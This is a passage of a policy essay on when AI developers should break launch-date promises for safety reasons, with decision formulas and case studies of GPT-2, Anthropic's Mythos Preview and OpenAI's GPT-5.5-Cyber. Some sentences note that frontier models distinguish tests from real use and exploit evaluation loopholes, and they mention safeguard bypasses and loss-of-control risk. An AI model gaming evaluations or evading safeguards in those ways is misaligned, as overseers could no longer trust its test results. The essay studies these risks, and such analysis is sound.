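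This loop is probably weaker than Obstfeld's, in which fear of devaluation makes the economic emergency worse. Expecting a delay doesn't make a model any better at hacking, and customers of a hosted model can often start using it soon after launch even if they haven't prepared. The danger is greater when other companies must plan around the date, as laptop makers did for Microsoft's Recall feature.

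The trouble in Obstfeld's examples arises because the government decides for itself when to devalue. He also considers a binding clause that permits a departure only after a shock of a specified size, so that people's nervousness could not trigger one. He doubts that governments could bind themselves to such a rule. A developer might come closer to binding itself by tying its clause to a test result that an outside evaluator can check, though it would still need to stop itself from changing the test.

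Later work also suggests that an escape clause can sometimes steady expectations. *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics* (Christiano and Takahashi, 2018) studies a model in which a particular clause in monetary policy can prevent unwanted outcomes. Obstfeld's result is therefore a reason to design escape clauses carefully rather than avoid them altogether.

### Which broken promises people punish

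In her 2003 article, Lohmann shifted the focus from the rule to its audience. A commitment restrains a policymaker only if some audience will notice a breach and can respond. The best audience would punish unjustified breaches and excuse justified ones, but few audiences are both powerful and well informed.

Voters can remove a government, but Lohmann argues that they follow monetary policy too loosely to tell many kinds of breach apart. They notice a devaluation because it makes the front page. German reunification led Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to adopt policies that didn't suit France. The French government might have had good reason to abandon the franc's fixed rate against the German mark, but Lohmann thought most French voters would have seen only a failure.

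Specialists can make finer distinctions. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a yearly target for money supply growth, and it regularly missed. Each time, it explained why to the economists, banks and trade unions that followed it closely, and Lohmann says its reputation did not suffer. However, Cukierman warns in *The credibility problem, EMU and Swedish monetary policy* that even occasional poor performance can damage a policy's credibility for a long time. The two views are compatible if specialists regarded the Bundesbank's misses as sensible responses to events.

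Many people watch an AI developer's launch date, as they do an exchange rate, but mainly specialists follow its safety framework, as they do a money-supply target. The developer may therefore face worse consequences for missing the launch date, even though it is the less important promise.

Lohmann may underestimate ordinary people. In the experiments on backing down, they readily forgave a president who had new information. But a customer may read a headline about a delay and never see the explanation, so a developer that wants people to excuse a safety delay has to reach them with a reason they can understand and believe.

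Lohmann also borrows an idea from German engineering, the *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first when a machine is under stress. It is cheap to repair, and its failure protects more valuable parts. A launch date can serve this purpose for a developer that cannot keep all its commitments, because a missed date is usually easier to repair than a breached safety commitment.

### Why the launch date should usually yield

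Launch dates and safety frameworks are both commitment devices, but they guard against opposite temptations. Without a launch date, a team may never release a model, because another month of work would almost always improve it. A safety framework is meant to stop a developer from postponing the remaining safeguards when it has spent heavily on a model and sees a rival about to launch.

A commitment should be hardest to break when the reason for breaking it is the temptation it was meant to guard against. A safety framework exists to withstand pressure to launch on time, so an approaching launch date can't be a good reason to relax it. A launch date is meant to control perfectionism, which is different from responding to new information about risk. If the evidence of risk is real, missing the date doesn't defeat the purpose of setting it.

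A developer should have to point to new information about risk, or to a safeguard that is taking longer than it had reason to expect, so that it can't use safety as an excuse for ordinary delay.

A framework can also be wrong. A test may overstate a model's abilities, as an early version of one of OpenAI's biology tests did, and the developer should then correct the test. A developer can check its motives by asking whether it would still relax the requirement if the launch were six months away. If it would not, the launch date is probably the reason for the change.

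Making a launch date firmer can therefore weaken a safety framework, even if nobody changes a word of the framework. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, provide a simple way to see this. In their model, a policymaker breaks a promise only when the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost of going back on it. The shock needed to justify a breach is:

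threshold = √(2hK)

Here h measures how much the policymaker dislikes inflation, and K is the loss from breaking the promise, which rises with the strength of the commitment. Because of the square root, quadrupling K doubles the shock needed to justify breaking the promise.

Suppose a safety framework requires a delay once danger reaches level 3 on some scale. If the developer has announced a loosely worded launch date, its managers would choose to delay at level 2, so the framework would never force a delay they didn't want. If the company then advertises an exact date and signs contracts around it, missing that date might do it four times as much harm, and the managers would delay voluntarily only at level 4. At level 3 they now want to launch, and only the framework requires them to delay. If its standard is vague, such as a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk, they have a strong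 incentive to interpret it leniently.

A developer can reduce this pressure by making its framework harder to break or its launch date easier to break. Cukierman and colleagues found that policymakers are less willing to commit firmly when they face a wider range of shocks. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts conclude that a central bank should be less independent or less strict when shocks are more variable. Both results suggest that developers should commit less firmly to launching models whose abilities are hard to predict.

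Firm dates make more sense after a developer has finished its main safety tests. But Cukierman and colleagues note that policymakers make strong commitments when they are already confident of keeping them, and by then they may no longer need them. Likewise, a release date set after testing does less to prevent endless postponement. A developer could partly address this by setting firm internal deadlines for the tests.

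### Paying to break a contract

When a company breaks a contract, American courts usually order it to pay expectation damages rather than force it to do what it agreed to do. These damages are meant to leave the other side as well off as if the company had kept its word. Richard Posner and other scholars who apply economics to law argue that a breach can therefore be efficient. If a company saves more by breaking a contract than the other side loses, it can compensate the other side in full and still be better off.

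For example, a developer might have promised a hospital group access to a model in June. A three-month delay would cost the hospitals $500,000, while launching without better safeguards would cause $3 million of expected damage, which the developer would have to pay for. If the developer delays and pays the hospitals $500,000, it saves an expected $2.5 million and the hospitals are no worse off.

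Critics object to efficient breach both in practice and in principle. Damages often fall short of the real loss, because American litigants usually pay their own lawyers and courts won't compensate losses that are too speculative. In *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), the legal scholar Daniel Friedmann argued that the same reasoning would let people take someone else's property whenever they valued it more and were willing to pay for it. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin objected that the law treats some morally wrong breaches as acceptable, and may make it harder for people to take their promises seriously.

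These objections have less force when a company breaks a contract to protect other people, since it isn't simply pursuing a better deal. In practice, though, most people waiting for a model have no contract and will receive no compensation for a delay, so the delay can be worthwhile for society as a whole and still leave them worse off.

Efficient breach offers much less support for breaking a safety commitment. The argument depends on compensation, and a developer can't compensate people who have died. It also couldn't easily identify and repay everyone affected by a large cyberattack. The potential victims usually have no agreement with the developer, so they can't negotiate a price for the risk.

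### What is still owed after a justified breach

Moral philosophers have also asked when someone may break a promise, and they consider more than whether breaking it would do more good than harm. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that a promise creates a real duty but that a more serious duty can override it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should be late if that would prevent a bad accident.

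Ross thought that a slightly better outcome doesn't justify breaking a promise. He imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it to produce 1,001 units for someone else, and he thought it would be wrong to break it for the extra unit. By this standard, a slight improvement in safety doesn't justify missing a release date that people rely on, but preventing serious harm easily would.

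In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon based the duty to keep a promise on the assurance that one person deliberately gives another. Someone who gives that assurance, knowing that the other person wants it, must do what they said unless the other person releases them or they have a special justification. Scanlon also described a weaker duty. Someone who has led others to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss they will suffer if it doesn't happen, for example by warning them in time.

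This distinction fits the different strengths of release commitments. Sam Altman's "in the coming months" created an expectation but gave little assurance about any particular day. A developer that tells a business customer to close down its old system because the replacement will arrive on 1 June has given much stronger assurance. A developer also can't ask all its users to free it from a public promise, so it will usually need a good enough reason to break one.

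Many promises also have unstated conditions. Someone who agrees to meet for lunch doesn't usually mean that they will come even if their child is in hospital. Most people would probably assume a launch date has a similar exception for a serious, newly discovered danger. A developer can less easily claim an unstated exception for a problem it could foresee when it made the promise, such as minors getting past the age checks for ChatGPT's adult mode.

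An implied condition and an overriding duty can justify the same delay, but they leave the developer with different obligations. If the promise never covered the emergency, the developer hasn't strictly broken it, though it should still warn people who may lose money. If the promise did cover the emergency but a more serious duty overrode it, Ross thought whoever broke it should try to make up for the loss. For a free model, a prompt warning and an honest explanation may be enough. A developer that took money for the promised model should also offer refunds, even if it was right to hold the model back.

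## How strong must the new risk information be?

New risk information is strong enough to justify a delay when the expected harm that only a delay would prevent is greater than the combined losses from waiting and from damaged credibility. The required probability of harm depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the model later. In a worked example with invented figures, a developer should postpone an open-weight release if the chance of a serious failure exceeds about 12%, but a hosted release only if it exceeds about 23%.

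### Four tests for a delay

A developer can put any new finding through four tests:

1. Is the information new since the promise?
2. Does it change the estimate of serious harm?
3. Would a delay reduce that harm?
4. Can the developer undo the harm after release?

Old information can still justify a delay, because a danger the developer ignored when it made the promise is just as real on launch day. But the developer will probably lose more credibility if it could have foreseen the problem, as with ChatGPT's adult mode.

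A finding can be new and worrying without changing the estimate of serious harm. If a developer set the release date expecting users to find a few ways around the model's refusals, discovering one barely changes that estimate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a type of ability only if it meets five criteria, which can also be used to assess a single finding. The ability must have a plausible route to harm and be measurable. The harm must be severe, impossible to achieve in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

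Quantifying the risk is harder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a kind of harm would occur without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, then estimates how much the models add. This method works better for cyberattacks, which have a long record, than for an AI system escaping human control, which has none.

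A delay can reduce harm if the developer uses it to fix the problem, learn how serious it is, or give defenders time to prepare, but none of these happens automatically. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that has to keep the monthly risk of losing control of its models below a ceiling. In one scenario, the company's final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Research at full effort takes 2.9 months to halve the danger, so the company needs at least 17 months. If the research is only half as productive, the company can't meet the ceiling within the 30 months allowed. These figures come from forecasters' judgements, not measurements, but the same problem affects a single release, since an extra month does little good if nobody knows how to use it.

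Time helps defenders only if they have something to work with, such as early access to the model or reports of the flaws it has found. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI began reporting two previously unknown flaws that the model had found during testing to the people who maintain the software. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish preparing before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release:

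chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is how fast defenders prepare, λ is how fast attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative values of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, the chance of success is 18% with a one-month head start, 42% with three months, and 70% with a year. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers are fast (4), the chance is only 11% with a year, and a longer head start barely raises it.

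Some harm can't be undone even with a hosted model. An attacker who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the developer withdraws the model. Hosting also offers little protection once someone steals the weights. As *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes, a developer whose weights leak can't shut down the systems that other people build with them.

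### A rule for weighing the answers

A developer can combine these considerations in a simple rule. It should delay when:

p × H × f > D + C

- p is the probability that releasing the model as planned would lead to a serious failure.
- H is the harm that such a failure would cause to everyone, not only to the developer.
- f is the share of that harm that only a delay would avert.
- D is the cost of waiting, including what users lose.
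- C is the credibility cost.

Suppose H is 500 units, D is 20 and C is 15. If the model has open weights and f is 0.6, a delay would avert 300 units of harm in the event of a failure. D and C add up to 35 units, so the delay is worthwhile if p is above 35/300, or about 11.7%.

If the developer hosts the model, withdrawing it later would avert half of those 300 units anyway. That reduces f to 0.3, so only 150 units depend on the delay, and the threshold rises to 35/150, about 23.3%. A developer that puts the chance of failure at 15% should therefore postpone the download but could launch the hosted service on time.

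The promise itself raises the threshold for delay. If the developer had announced nothing, C would be zero and the threshold would be 6.7% for open weights or 13.3% for a hosted model. People the model might hurt could fairly object that a company's embarrassment shouldn't count against their safety. But lost credibility also harms others, such as customers who can no longer plan around the company's dates, and a cautious developer could count only that harm in C.

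The rule applies only where the safety framework leaves the developer a choice. If required safeguards aren't ready, the developer should delay the release regardless of p.

### When the size of the harm is uncertain

Developers can rarely estimate H precisely. If the true figure could be ten times lower or ten times higher than 500, the threshold changes enormously:

| Harm from a serious failure (H) | Delay an open-weight release if p exceeds | Delay a hosted release if p exceeds |
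|---|---|---|
| 50 | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough |
| 500 | 11.7% | 23.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.2% | 2.3% |

At 50 units, even a certain failure wouldn't justify the delay, because the losses from waiting would exceed the harm averted. If the developer thinks all three figures are equally likely, it should use their average, 1,850, rather than the middle figure. The threshold then falls to about 3.2% for open weights and 6.3% for a hosted model. This kind of uncertainty favours delay, because the highest estimate raises the average much more than the lowest lowers it.

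This makes the rule easy to abuse, since anyone who wants a delay can imagine a disaster a hundred times worse. If a developer can't describe step by step how the model would cause the larger harm, it should give its estimate of that harm little weight. Using the average also assumes that large failures are as likely as small ones. If the worst outcomes are the least likely, the developer should multiply each harm by its own probability and add the results.

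### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

A developer can sometimes wait briefly and learn more before choosing between launching and a full delay. Economists worked out the value of doing so for environmental decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies choices that can permanently damage the environment when the cost of that damage is uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a planned motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. It shows that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

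Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea with two periods. If A and B are the uncertain benefits of two choices, the value of learning before choosing is:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E is the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth before picking the better option, and the second is the result for someone who has to pick now. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the same choice.

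Suppose the open-weight model in the example has an 8% chance of serious failure. Launching it now carries 24 units of expected avoidable harm, while a full delay carries a loss of 35, so the developer should launch if those are the only options. Now suppose one more test would show for certain whether the model was dangerous. If the test could finish before the launch date, the developer would launch on time in the 92% of cases where the model was safe and delay in the other 8%, losing 35 units. The average loss would be only 2.8 units, which is 21.2 less than launching without the test.

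If the test can't finish in time, the developer has to miss the date to run it. Suppose a short delay causes 5 units of harm from waiting and the full 15 units from lost credibility. The average harm is then 21.2 units, slightly better than launching now. For the hosted model, launching now carries only 12 units of expected avoidable harm, so the developer should keep to the date. The loss of credibility cancels most of the value of a late test, which is a good reason to test early.

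If the developer learns nothing from the test, it has lost 20 units and still faces the original 24. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise concludes that delay gains nothing when further information can't resolve the uncertainty. A developer that postpones a launch "to study the risks" should therefore be able to name the study, its end date, and the result that would change its decision.

The theory has limits even when waiting is informative. Damage can continue during the wait, as the OECD notes about climate change, and delaying a launch does not address dangerous models already in use. The theory also applies most clearly to all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish weights, and less clearly to how widely to offer a hosted model. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits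 correctly. A developer with only a rough idea of p and H would probably gain more from improving those estimates than from refining the theory.

### Which evidence should count most

Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model could help cause serious harm. The likelihood of that harm also depends on whether anyone would misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them. Still, crossing a threshold is usually enough to justify a delay if the safeguards aren't ready, because the developer chose the threshold in advance for this purpose. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' safety frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and in how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold.

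When a developer only knows that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the danger is less likely, but waiting may be more valuable because further tests could settle the question. For Astra, they did so within 25 days. OpenAI's framework also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what users might eventually get a model to do, so a result just below the threshold deserves some caution. But a developer should say what evidence would rule the danger out. Otherwise it could say "cannot rule out" about almost any powerful new model.

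A safeguard failure is more direct evidence, because it shows that someone can reach an ability the developer meant to block. Its importance depends on how much it exposes, which was the main dispute over Fable 5. Under OpenAI's framework, the company first checks the evidence and then reviews whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but an automatic halt isn't required. If testers find a serious bypass shortly before launch, the developer should finish that review before releasing the model, since attackers might find it too.

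An incident with another model may involve real harm, but it is less specific to the model about to launch. It matters more if both models share training methods or monitoring systems. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face alongside Astra's test results as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. It concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so the incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's research systems than about a public release.

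A developer can respond to an incident by testing whether the new model fails in the same way. A good result weakens the case for delay but doesn't remove it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

OpenAI aims for tests with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm. Making a test more sensitive usually improves recall but produces more false alarms.

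Suppose 5% of similar models would fail seriously if released as planned. A test catches 90% of those dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 32% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify delaying either an open-weight or a hosted release. If the test instead flags 30% of safe models, the chance falls to about 14%, which still justifies delaying the open-weight release but not the hosted one.

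Most of the alarms are false in both cases. Delay can still be right because missing a real danger does much more harm than waiting unnecessarily. With the figures in the example, a developer could accept seven false alarms for every real one before an open-weight release, and three before a hosted release.

A second test can prevent many unnecessary delays. If a model fails the more accurate test and then passes an independent test that is equally accurate, its chance of being dangerous drops from 32% back to 5%. Two tests often share weaknesses, though, so the second result should usually count for less.

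Repeated false alarms can also raise the credibility cost. If C rises from 15 to 40 because customers no longer believe the company's warnings, the threshold for delaying the open-weight model rises from 11.7% to 20%. The developer would then release some models that it would previously have delayed.

### Does only the added risk count?

If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a delay may prevent little harm because attackers can use the rival's model instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that an open release adds to that from existing alternatives. Good alternatives reduce f in the rule. If f falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the threshold for delaying the open-weight release rises from 11.7% to 70%.

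The argument is serious because a developer that ignored alternatives could cause damaging delays that protected nobody. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the results of the Fable 5 bypass. Under one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards.

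But an alternative matters only to people who can use it. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. An open release might give a teenager a great deal of new capability while adding little to a foreign intelligence agency's.

A rival's hosted model is also a poor comparison for an open-weight release, because the rival can withdraw its model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and also warns against judging new models only by those already available, as do Wallace and colleagues in their study of gpt-oss. If each release is 10% more dangerous than the last, every developer can say it added only a little danger, but the total more than doubles after eight releases.

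*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that a company may wrongly conclude that lowering its safeguards to a rival's level would leave total risk unchanged. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless product adds harm even if the first is just as careless. A company that lowers its standards could also lead many others to do the same.

The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each must account for a substantial share of the total risk. A commenter replied with the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing the feared outcome. The total chance is 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one of them stops. The argument is tempting because the arithmetic is correct for one developer acting alone. But all three could use it to justify continuing, even though the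 risk would disappear if they all stopped.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies don't consistently specify whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI's framework does both, comparing a model's biological abilities with the tools available in 2021 but taking rivals' current models into account in its escape clause for competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards are clear and consistent but can handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

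A developer can compare its model with those already available to estimate what its own delay would achieve, and set a fixed limit on the total risk it is willing to accept. If a model exceeds that limit, the availability of a similar rival model shouldn't be enough to justify releasing it. This will sometimes mean accepting a delay that prevents little harm by itself, but without a fixed limit, the total risk could keep rising in small steps.

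### The harm of withholding a useful model

Waiting can also cause serious harm. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them before attackers exploit them, and limits like those on Astra block some of that work. If counting such harm raises D in the example from 20 to 80, the threshold for delay rises to about 32% for open weights and 63% for the hosted model.

Delaying a release can hold back defenders more than attackers. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers who can't use the withheld model take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, while defenders take about 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. In another of Commey's examples, however, defenders find substitutes much faster, and releasing the model adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders'.

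Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of them, and keeping the model under the developer's control did so in 18%. The second figure rose to 32% when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one. The model therefore doesn't show whether developers should usually publish or withhold. It is more useful for identifying what they need to measure, including how quickly each group could get a substitute and how quickly defenders could use access to build working protection.

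OpenAI expects advanced hacking abilities to spread quickly beyond a few leading American companies. If so, the first weeks of a delay will usually be the most valuable. In Commey's baseline, the first three months of a head start help defenders more than the next nine, while everyone without access keeps losing out for as long as the delay lasts.

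## Can a staged release keep the promise and limit the risk?

A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe can release it in steps, and can still keep its promise if people get roughly what it told them to expect. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and saw very little misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, nine weeks before it offered the public a safeguarded model of the same class. Anthropic and these organisations found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, but the maintainers of free software fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

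### How the stages work

A developer can limit the model's size, who may use it, what it will do for them, or how much they can use it. Each limit lets the developer check something different before expanding the release.

| What the developer limits | Example | What it can check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | GPT-2 in 2019 | Whether anyone misuses the smaller, weaker versions |
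| Users | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Whether defenders are fixing flaws, and whether safeguards for the public are ready |
| Abilities | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Whether users get around the blocks, and how much harmless work the blocks stop |
| Rate of use | A daily cap for each account | Whether monitoring catches misuse while the volume is still low |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. There is no standard interval between stages, and serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that fixes the date of each stage in advance may therefore reach the next one before it has learned anything.

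A first stage with no observed misuse is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If 1,000 randomly chosen people use a model and none of them misuses it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 people among a million users. Early users are also rarely a random sample. Vetted security teams can show a developer how useful a model is for defence, but the developer can learn almost nothing from their good behaviour about what criminals would do with it. Before opening a model to the public, a developer also needs skilled testers who try to misuse it.

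### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and released a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts.

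Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing working code. These people showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not watch governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way, although it thought such groups had the most resources and motivation to misuse the model.

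OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the versions it was withholding. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people fake news stories hand-picked from the model's best output. People found stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, and stories from each of the two larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picked stories also found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. These results were useful for deciding on the last stage because they suggested that the biggest model would add little to the risk from the one already public.

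The evidence on detecting machine-written text was less reassuring. A simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest version to 74% on the largest. OpenAI built a better detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest version, but even that would raise many false alarms on a website where people wrote most of the posts. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people.

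By November, OpenAI had concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". Withholding the model was also becoming less useful. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich had also built a copy but decided not to release it after talking to other researchers.

Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and Anthropic faced the same complaint over Mythos. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the two launches because both companies publicised a model's dangers while withholding it from most people. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI seems to have overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2, since a similar model was public and OpenAI saw no significant move towards misuse. But it couldn't have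 known that in February 2019, and waiting nine months for a free research model did little harm.

### Mythos Preview for selected defenders

The early stages of GPT-2's release gave everyone a weaker model, whereas Anthropic gave a few organisations a very capable one. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview and a programme for using it defensively, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

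Participants could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

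Anthropic said it would release models of this class to the public once its safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, which is a sensible way to learn about them without risking the worst failures. But it did not say what test score or other result would show that the safeguards were ready.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, saying it was now confident in them. Given how long testers had spent attacking the safeguards before the launch, Anthropic had probably almost finished them by 2 June. But because Anthropic hadn't published a standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had decided to accept more risk.

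### What defenders did with nine weeks

Large organisations benefited a lot from early access. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

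Anthropic also did its own search of open-source software. The table combines figures from its May update, a 22 May copy of its public dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) posted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the figures Anthropic (2026) published on the dashboard in November.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
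| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Few fixes were available when Fable 5 reached the public. Anthropic explained in May that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes the details. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

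Most of the 90-day periods for the flaws reported in May had ended by November, but checking and reporting were still slow. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them to maintainers. It had sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the same independent check.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in the detailed public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard. He also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

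Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Anthropic's early estimates of how many serious flaws it had found may therefore be too high.

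The German site KIberblick replied in *Glasswing* (2026) that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the figures. It pointed out that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The total benefit is larger than the ledger shows, but nobody outside those companies can measure it. Even by the dashboard's higher count, 88% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch.

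VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

Early access helped most where the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it. Anthropic reported that businesses using one of its publicly available models had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they were working on their own code. For open-source software, a longer head start would probably have achieved less than paying more people to check and fix the flaws the model had already found.

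### OpenAI's vetted version of GPT-5.5

OpenAI offered different users different levels of access at almost the same time. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April 2026 and began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Security workers who passed OpenAI's checks could use the same model with fewer refusals, for jobs such as analysing malware and checking patches. Only defenders of critical infrastructure could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

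From June, individuals with the most permissive access had to use phishing-resistant logins. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems met that standard. OpenAI still blocked vetted users from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software or attacking other people's systems. *Trusted Access for Cyber* also prohibits organisations from passing their access on to customers or other outsiders.

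OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* put it roughly level with Mythos on hacking benchmarks. If that is right, the public had been using GPT-5.5, with underlying abilities similar to those of Mythos, for about a month when Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. Either OpenAI had accepted more risk, or Anthropic was underrating OpenAI's safeguards. The two programmes' results are hard to compare because OpenAI did not publish how many flaws its vetted users had fixed.

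### Who has to wait

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its programme had room for about 200 organisations, which is 0.1% of the total if 200,000 need the tools. Most small companies were outside the programme, and they have fewer staff to deal with AI-assisted attacks.

There is still a good argument for starting with large organisations. When Mozilla uses Mythos to fix Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the early group also included companies that sell security products, and a smaller competitor without access might reasonably suspect that safety was not the only reason it was excluded.

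*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board would make commercial favouritism less likely, but it would need time and expertise to assess applicants. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind.

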